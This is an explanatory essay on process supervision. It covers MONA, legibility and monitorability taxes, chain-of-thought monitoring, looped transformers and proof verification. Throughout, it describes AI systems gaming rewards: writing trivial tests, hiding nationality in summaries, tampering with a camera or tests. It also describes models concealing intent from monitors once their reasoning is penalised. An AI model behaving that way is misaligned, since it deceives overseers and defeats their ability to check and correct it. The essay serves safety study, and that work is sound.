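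Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded if it passes them. Thorough tests get 0.09 from the supervisor and lead to an average reward of 0.60 for the program. Very easy tests get 0.08 and lead to 1.00. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is higher, at 1.08 against 0.69. MONA favours the thorough tests because it judges the tests only by the supervisor's score. The supervisor doesn't have to notice that easy tests are the start of a bad plan, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

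MONA likewise reinforces good plans only if the supervisor sees their value in advance. Thorough tests, for example, pay off only later. If both kinds of test scored 0.08, training would not reinforce one more than the other, and the model's choice would depend on its existing habits.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the system no training incentive to influence later states or rewards. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an action that looks best to the supervisor may happen to set up an unwanted plan. MONA also doesn't prevent the system from gaming its reward within a single step.

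### Two tasks for a language model

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether credit passed back from the second step to the first.

The first task was the one in the example, with 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. Ordinary training achieved the higher reward, but after about 500 training steps the model was writing tests that proved very little, and its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. Training with MONA achieved a lower reward but produced better programs.

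It's less clear why MONA's tests were good. Another language model scored them, with instructions to check only whether they were valid and correct. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said this scorer probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

In the second task, the model had to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The model earned 1 for the rewarded decision and lost 1 for any other, so the best average reward it could get without using nationality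 was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | close to 1 | about 0.4 |
| Penalties for mentioning nationality | almost none | almost none |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | reward fell sharply | little change |

The model trained in the ordinary way had learned to hide information about nationality in its summaries. Training with MONA lost roughly 0.6 of the reward, but all of that came from a strategy the developers didn't want, so by their standard the loss was almost nothing.

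The task was also easy for MONA because the applications contained only a handful of facts and the summaries had no length limit. The model could repeat nearly everything, even though nothing in the reward for the summary encouraged it to include useful facts. Lindner told Filan that he would expect performance to drop with long applications and short summaries. The obvious remedy would be to have the supervisor also check whether a summary kept the relevant information, but the result would then depend on how well the supervisor could judge that.

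Both tasks had a flawed reward, so a method that earned less of it could still produce better work. With an accurate reward, earning less under MONA would be a real loss of capability, and neither task measures that. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post about the work asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for having exploitable rewards. The researchers wanted such tests too, but said they had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models in more realistic settings, with or without MONA.

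### A grid world with adjustable foresight

The third experiment measures the loss of capability more directly, because the researchers could vary the quality of the supervisor's foresight. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes towards a hole in one corner. It is supposed to deliver one box, which a camera then detects, ending the episode. The agent earns 1 for each delivered box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. But if the agent interferes with the camera, it can continue and collect a second reward.

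To simulate a supervisor, the researchers computed an expert policy that delivers exactly one box. They based the approval for each action on the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. Interfering with the camera earns no extra approval, because the expert policy would never take advantage of it.

They then varied the horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. A horizon of one is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. With exact approval, the agent did what the researchers wanted at a horizon of one, but it interfered with the camera from more starting positions as the horizon grew.

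Next they added random noise to the approval to make it less accurate. One step towards the hole improves the expert's prospects by only about 0.01, while the noise in some runs had a standard deviation of 0.9. Approval that noisy is a very poor guide to the next move, and an agent with too short a horizon often failed the task. A longer horizon compensated for the noise, presumably because it included the reward for delivering a box.

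Lindner said the workable range with noisy approval was something like five to 15 steps. With fewer steps the agent was incompetent, and with more it exploited the camera. More noise raised the lower limit but barely changed the upper one, which depends on how many steps the exploit takes to yield reward. The workable range therefore shrank as the supervisor got worse, though more slowly than Lindner had expected.

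In these experiments, strict one-step approval reduced the agent's performance when the supervisor's forecasts were poor. The researchers could restore that performance only by letting some later rewards count, which brings back some of the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did, so having a bad supervisor can be worse for safety than having no supervisor.

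In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest harmful plan, so they would have to choose a cautiously short horizon. The system would then perform acceptably only if the approval was good.

A longer horizon usually, but not always, makes an agent more capable. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends with −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove a general rule about the tradeoff between performance and safety as the horizon changes.

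The random noise was also a mild kind of error, because it was as likely to raise an action's score as to lower it. Byrnes's auditor errs systematically, by missing the value of useful actions she doesn't understand. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could cause more trouble. He expected a somewhat longer horizon would often make up for them, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Where the approval comes from

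The supervisor in the grid world was an expert policy that the researchers computed from the correct reward. A real developer would need another source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources by how much each depends on outcomes.

The most cautious option is to approve an action only if it would help the supervisors finish the task themselves. This rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. A less restrictive option is to forecast how useful the action will be if the AI carries on. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Supervisors could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. But traders might correctly predict a high reward for the loan summaries without mentioning that the reward came from hidden information. The least cautious option is to wait for the actual result and reward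 the earlier actions accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers expect performance to rise and safety to fall along this ranking. This expectation still rests mostly on argument, but they tested one of the riskier options on the loan task. An unchanging copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the resulting reward served as the approval for that summary. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy made the rewarded decision, and nationality affected the decisions again.

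In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried approval learned from examples. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to interference with the camera. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares Heath's best result with data the original team released.

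| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Exploited the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The drop from 99.9 to 11.9 per cent may be due to too little training, since the agent with learned approval had about 650 times less of it. The zero in the second row is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into the hole is unlikely to manage a longer plan. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. Measuring how much learned approval itself reduces performance would require training agents with exact and learned approval for the same number of steps, and for long enough that the agent with exact approval succeeds.

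### How much such a system could do

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results that bear on Byrnes's prediction. If the approval matches the long-term value of each action under the best possible strategy, MONA finds such a strategy. If it matches the value under an expert's own strategy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose an expert would succeed 60 per cent of the time after their usual action, but 70 per cent of the time after another that they rarely think of. If they score both accurately, MONA learns the second action, and it can make similar improvements at every other step.

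One-step approval therefore doesn't limit a system to what its supervisor would have done. But the proofs assume accurate scores, and Byrnes objects that auditors of ambitious projects can't provide them. The experiments don't settle this either, because none included a project whose useful steps were hard for the supervisor to recognise. The language-model tasks had two steps, and the grid world had 16 squares and a near-perfect expert.

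The researchers concede part of Byrnes's point. They write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", and that a system trained with it would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. Lindner nevertheless thinks that such systems could become significantly superhuman, enough to automate alignment research, because he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. He also notes that developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, which is close to MONA. The usefulness of chatbots is some evidence that this kind of training can produce capable systems, but rating one response is much easier than judging one action in a long project.

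Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to deceive the supervisor. Lindner suggests that developers might let an agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't do irreversible harm. He expects approval to be expensive, though in some experiments MONA needed less data because it found good first steps more easily.

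A reader of the researchers' post worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn to take actions that look good but achieve nothing. One of the researchers replied that the agent might sometimes click the wrong link when booking a restaurant but would then go back and correct itself. He recommended showing the supervisor the immediate result of each click, saying this seemed safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. He took no position on whether the agent would perform as well as one trained on outcomes.

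In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because serious reward hacking was rare and developers could still detect and fix it. That advice is now out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes against explicit instructions. Developers now have more reason to accept some loss of measured performance, but the core MONA team has moved on to other work.

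Filan proposed an experiment that could measure the ceiling. Researchers would train a Go program with MONA, with approval coming from a program about as strong as a good amateur, and see how far the new program surpassed its supervisor. Filan doubted that Move 37 was out of reach, because Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it, and a top professional might have rated it highly. Some of the new opening moves found by Go programs are harder to appreciate, but he thought that looking about ten moves ahead was often enough to see their point. Letting the supervisor look that far ahead would be modest help in a game of around 200 moves. If the program stayed near amateur level even with that help, Byrnes's prediction would look much stronger.

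## What it costs to keep reasoning readable

If training rewards only a model's answers, the model can write steps that nobody can follow, or do most of its reasoning inside the network and write very little. Supervisors can only judge steps they can read, so the tradeoffs of process supervision include any accuracy or computing that developers give up to keep reasoning readable.

Readability covers both legibility, which is how easily someone can check that a solution is correct, and monitorability, which is how well they can tell from the reasoning what the model did and why. A tidy proof can be legible without showing how the model found it, while even messy notes can reveal a plan to cheat.

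### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses on school arithmetic when its solutions must be legible. They began with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made it much more accurate, but its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

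Hired checkers had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. They were reliable on the original model's solutions, but slower and less accurate on the trained model's. They did worst on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking matters most.

To keep the solutions legible, the researchers trained the model in a game against a much smaller one. The small model, the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The large model, the prover, plays one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round starts with a new verifier, trained on a mixture that includes the prover's earlier solutions so that it gets better at detecting convincing but incorrect ones. The verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM), which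 means its training labels show only whether the final answer is correct, so no one has to label individual steps.

The reward that worked best prioritized being convincing over being correct. The table shows how it applies to four solutions by a helpful prover. The scores are invented and are relative to the average for the same problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward |
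|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to follow | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong and hard to follow | −0.3 | −1 |

In this setup, a correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets a lower reward than a wrong one that convinces it. Training can therefore steer the model away from methods that work but are hard to check, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

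After several rounds, the hired checkers could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and far more of the prover's solutions were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the problems at either extreme.

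They also warn that they may have overstated the loss in capability, because they used one text as both the model's working and its explanation. A developer could instead let one model reason freely and train a second to turn the result into a clear proof. For arithmetic this could remove most of the loss, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. It wouldn't help a supervisor who wants to know why an agent chose an action, because the second model's explanation might leave out the real reason.

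The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers could have stopped the answers-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. They also used only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. The experiment is good evidence that long training on answers can make reasoning unreadable, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose by keeping its reasoning readable on difficult work.

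### Longer reasoning from a smaller model

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead measured the extra computing needed to keep reasoning readable. The company built 13 evaluations in which a second model, the monitor, reads a model's reasoning and predicts something about that model's behaviour. In some, the researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor detects that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In a third kind, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

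A good monitor has to catch the behaviour without raising too many false alarms, so the score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Suppose a hint changed 100 answers and had no effect on another 100. If the monitor flags 70 of the first group and 10 of the second, its sensitivity is 0.70, its specificity is 0.90 and its score is 0.63. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 20 per cent of cases with no false alarms scores only 0.20, but it can still be useful.

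In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also usually easier to monitor. But monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI trained a family of models to test how size affects monitorability, varying the amount of initial training by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared them at several lengths of reasoning. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor.

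Comparing two models with invented figures illustrates how much extra compute it takes to keep reasoning readable. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| | Parameters | Tokens written | Relative computing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 80% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 2 | 82% |
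| Small model, long reasoning | 10 billion | 20,000 | 2 | 80% |

Replacing the large model's brief reasoning with the small model's long reasoning keeps accuracy at 80 per cent but doubles the computing, a tax of 100 per cent on Leike's measure. With that much computing, a developer could instead let the large model reason for longer and reach 82 per cent. At equal computing, easier monitoring therefore lowers accuracy by two percentage points. OpenAI calls such a loss a monitorability tax, and describes the loss of capability in its own models as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

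The small model also has to write 20 times as many tokens, one after another. It writes each token faster, but users might still wait longer for an answer, and OpenAI's comparison didn't include waiting time. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests were close to the training tasks, so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar work, where a bigger model's broader knowledge might matter more.

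A developer can ask follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious, which avoids an added cost on every query. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the monitor did better after someone asked the model whether it had used a hint or done something "sketchy". Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before it replied, because the replies themselves revealed less.

### What training on answers does to monitorability

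Training on answers doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early in training and then changed little. These are only two runs from one company, and OpenAI warns that much longer training could still reduce monitorability. Kirchner and colleagues' arithmetic experiment found that training on answers made reasoning harder to read. The two results don't conflict, since a monitor can often pick out a hint or a plan to cheat in text that a person couldn't check in 45 seconds.

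Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied the early rise in two much smaller models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on different kinds of task, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and measured monitorability mostly with planted hints. The table below shows changes in the monitorability score, averaged over both models. Instruction-following tasks require a model to obey explicit constraints that a program can check.

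| Training tasks | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, as in OpenAI's runs. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from the first 300 steps, which counts lucky fluctuations as gains. But the 4-billion-parameter model became much harder to monitor on programming questions after training on science.

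Adding instruction-following tasks to training appears to improve monitorability. After 600 steps on the other tasks, another 600 on instruction following raised the larger model's best score to 0.639, compared with 0.542 for training without it. The smaller model reached 0.566 instead of 0.420. But training on instruction following alone substantially reduced the smaller model's performance on other tasks, so a developer might have to give up some capability to get the improvement.

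Across the experiments, capability and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied between subjects and models. In one comparison, Xiong and colleagues raised the smaller model's output limit during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Its performance improved slightly, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor concerns how long a trained model thinks about a question, whereas a higher limit during training may teach a model to ramble.

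Problem difficulty had a larger effect. Xiong and colleagues sorted the training problems by how often the smaller model solved them. That model's average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. On mathematics, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The researchers think that rare successes gave the model too little feedback to settle into consistent ways of reasoning. Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions, perhaps because a model that can't work out an answer uses the hint without mentioning it. If larger models behave the same way, their reasoning will be least informative on the hardest tasks, where developers most need to supervise it.

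A high monitorability score may also overstate how much the model relies on its written reasoning. In the more monitorable models, the final answer tended to draw more on the question and less on the reasoning, as measured by the network's attention. Xiong and colleagues warn that such reasoning could be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. To check, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, but agreement varied a lot between subjects for the smaller model.

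### Why developers leave reasoning alone

If monitors can find bad reasoning, an obvious next step is to penalise it. But a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time, and a shortcut that tampers with the tests always passes. The developer subtracts 0.7 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions now gets 0.3, less than the average of 0.4 for an honest attempt, so the penalty discourages it. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention still gets 1, so once a few of these appear in training, the reward makes them more common.

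Google put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any product. Terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, along with its finding that the terms stayed roughly as common in a comparable run with hidden reasoning. The pressure is therefore the likely cause. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising thoughts about cheating may improve performance in the short run, but leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and can teach a model to hide its intent.

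OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. If developers want to show users reasoning that complies with content rules, it suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up. Google likewise avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also asks other companies to keep reasoning transparent. DeepSeek, by contrast, gave R1 a mild reward for keeping its reasoning in one language.

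Process supervision could also teach a model to hide its reasoning, because rewarding written steps puts training pressure on them. The risk seems to depend on what the reward checks. A model that leaves out a calculation it needs will often get the answer wrong, so a reward for correct calculations gives it little reason to hide them. But it can change the tests without first writing "I'll change the tests". In Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, rewarding accurate claims made the final move depend more on the written reasoning. However, their program checked facts about chess positions, and there is no reason to expect the same result from a reward for reasoning that looks honest.

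Developers can avoid training on the reasoning they monitor. They can leave the chain of thought unsupervised and give step rewards only to a separate written solution, as Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion about a second model would allow. Or they can supervise actions, as one-step approval does, and use the reasoning only for monitoring. Both options preserve the reasoning as evidence for the monitor, but developers give up some control over how the model thinks. A supervisor who sees a plan to tamper with the tests can stop the action or repair the tests, but can't simply train the model against such plans.

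Even a strict rule against rewarding reasoning doesn't remove all the pressure on it. OpenAI points out that length limits encourage models to write less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in poorly rewarded answers. Hiding reasoning can also make a model perform worse, which provides some protection. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This protection lasts only as long as models have to write to solve hard problems.

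### Reasoning inside the network

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers. A network can get a similar benefit without writing more tokens if some of its layers pass their results back to earlier ones, so that it uses the same layers several times before it produces each token. This design is called recurrent depth or a looped transformer.

A looped network that runs the same 100 layers twice does about as much computing per token as one with 200 different layers, but it has to store only half as many. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that such a network might reason nearly as well as the deeper one and cost less to run because it needs less memory. Looping can also make the written reasoning sparser. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 sequential operations and a network can do 50 of them per token. It has to write at least 20 tokens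 of intermediate results. If looping doubles the operations per token, ten tokens are enough, and a supervisor sees half as many steps.

OpenAI introduced recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's safety documentation, as Understanding AI quotes it, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models and says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything first were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20 per cent of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent.

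The model is also much more capable than its predecessor. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* gives scores of 72.6 per cent for Astra and 65.7 for GPT-5.6 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In OpenAI's simulations, the average task took about 40 minutes, down from 75. The gain was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

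The scores and the fall in monitorability both come from comparing two generations of product, which can differ in training data, size and much else, so neither shows how much looping contributed. Understanding AI notes that smarter models may write less down, whatever their design. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model on the same data with the same total computing, one with loops and one without, and let the version without loops use the computing it saves for longer written reasoning.

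Smaller experiments have compared written reasoning with reasoning in internal states more directly, with mixed results. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. With the small model GPT-2, Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning on GSM8K but more accurate on a logic task that required planning ahead, and it took fewer reasoning steps on both. GPT-2 is far weaker than Astra, and these results don't establish that reasoning in internal states is better for the same amount of computing.

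Astra still writes out its reasoning on harder problems, though more briefly than earlier models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model with a fixed number of loops also has the same theoretical limit as one with a fixed number of layers. But a developer can keep adding loops, and a chain of thought can become too sparse to supervise long before it disappears.

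Three former OpenAI safety researchers have asked frontier companies not to make further changes that reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Understanding AI reports that Pachocki shares the worry but thinks OpenAI has not gone very far in that direction. If looping improves performance for the same amount of computing, a company that limits it will give up some performance even if it never rewards any reasoning steps, and the gap will grow as its competitors add more loops.

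## Tests on proofs and long agent tasks

In most of the experiments so far, a program could check the result as soon as the model finished. A proof has no separate result to check, because the problem already states the conclusion. An agent, a model that acts through tools or in a simulated world, may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Outcome supervision provides less information in both cases, so feedback on steps could add more capability.

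### Why a right answer doesn't make a proof

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. A model calculates that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9, guesses that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, and answers 10,000. The answer is right, but the model never showed that the pattern continues, and patterns like this can break. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41.

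If the task is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, good and bad attempts end with the same line. A developer can't tell them apart by comparing final lines, so any useful reward has to come from judging the argument.

Training on answers also doesn't seem to teach models to judge whether a proof is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

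### A grader and a second grader

The researchers, who work at DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. DeepSeek then trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

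$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward ignores the listed faults. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist, much as the model in the face-mask problem earned full marks for 12. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

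The verifier's score then became the main reward for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. DeepSeek noticed that a prover asked to assess its own work tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the prover also had to grade its own proof, and training rewarded it for grading honestly:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

The second term is high only if the score the prover gives itself matches the verifier's and its criticisms are sound. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming the format is correct.

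| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with sound reasons | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with sound reasons | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. This gives it an incentive to look for mistakes before it finishes.

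As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek began to label new proofs by running the verifier many times and having the meta-verifier confirm any faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human annotators. DeepSeek says that, in spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### Competition results

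Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs on three competitions.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were high enough for gold medals. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Training on the quality of arguments can therefore produce a very capable prover, at least by the standards of late 2025.

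These scores required a lot of computation at run time. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, producing up to 512 new ones per round, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A hard problem could therefore take more than 8,000 proofs. DeepSeek compared the model with other companies' models but not with a version trained only on final answers, so the results don't show how much grading arguments helped. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of 91 problems with a single attempt at each proof, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs.

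### Between process and outcome supervision

Grading a whole argument combines features of process and outcome supervision. The grade depends on the steps, so a proof that reaches the right conclusion through a broken step gets 0. But the prover gets only one number for the whole proof, so a bad line also counts against the good ones, as it does with an outcome reward. The verifier identifies the fault in written criticisms, but the prover uses those only when it revises a proof.

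In Lightman and colleagues' small experiments, labels of this kind helped more than answer labels but less than labels that located the mistake. If the same holds for proofs, DeepSeek's method gets part of the benefit of process supervision and could gain more by crediting individual steps.

DeepSeek also rewards the finished proof and the self-assessment, not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Putting no direct pressure on the chain of thought helps preserve its monitorability. The prover can explore any approach as long as its final proof passes checking. However, readers may learn little from the proof about how the model found it.

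The usual comparison of accuracy with and without process supervision is only partly possible for tasks like these, because they have no final answer for an outcome-trained model to learn from. This supports Ought's reply that judging the work can add capability where results are missing, but in a weaker form than Ought intended, since DeepSeek judged finished arguments and didn't divide the task into separately supervised parts.

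Other groups have since built on the approach. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter verifier that is also trained with a meta-verifier's reward. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On proofs held out from training, it scored 82.1 on a measure that balances catching bad proofs against rejecting good ones, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Google's Aletheia with extending the method from olympiads to research mathematics. Aletheia has separate components for writing, checking and revising proofs.

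### A program that checks every step

Verifiers like these can be wrong. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids that problem. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author has to write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and show that $2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$. Lean rejects the proof if any of this is missing, even if it looks obvious to a person.

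Until recently, few people had the patience to write long proofs in this form. AI has made this much less laborious. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code themselves, and that Anthropic had just formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem with little fuss.

Lean can now check proofs at the frontier of research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two variables and the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, a computer can easily find it by choosing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture says that when no solution satisfies every rule, telling whether the best one satisfies nearly all of them or hardly any is as hard as the hardest problems in the large class NP. The complexity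 theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a Lean version.

This shows that a program can check every step of a major new result, but not that step rewards produced the proof. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, one internal model wrote all 722 manuscripts in the release, mostly from a single prompt telling it to present a full solution. That account describes how OpenAI used the model but doesn't cover what it rewarded in training. The release also hints at the value of formal checking, since the three manuscripts later withdrawn all came from a group without Lean proofs.

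Lean could supply rewards for outcomes or for steps. Rewarding a model only when its complete proof passes is outcome supervision, but the model can't earn that reward by luck or with a wrong argument. A developer could also reward each step that Lean accepts. But Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, so a model could collect rewards for proving that 0 = 0, then that 1 = 1, without ever approaching the theorem. A step reward based on Lean would also need some measure of progress, or a rule that only complete proofs count. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean to ground the step supervision of verifiers that read proofs in ordinary language.

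### What Lean leaves to people

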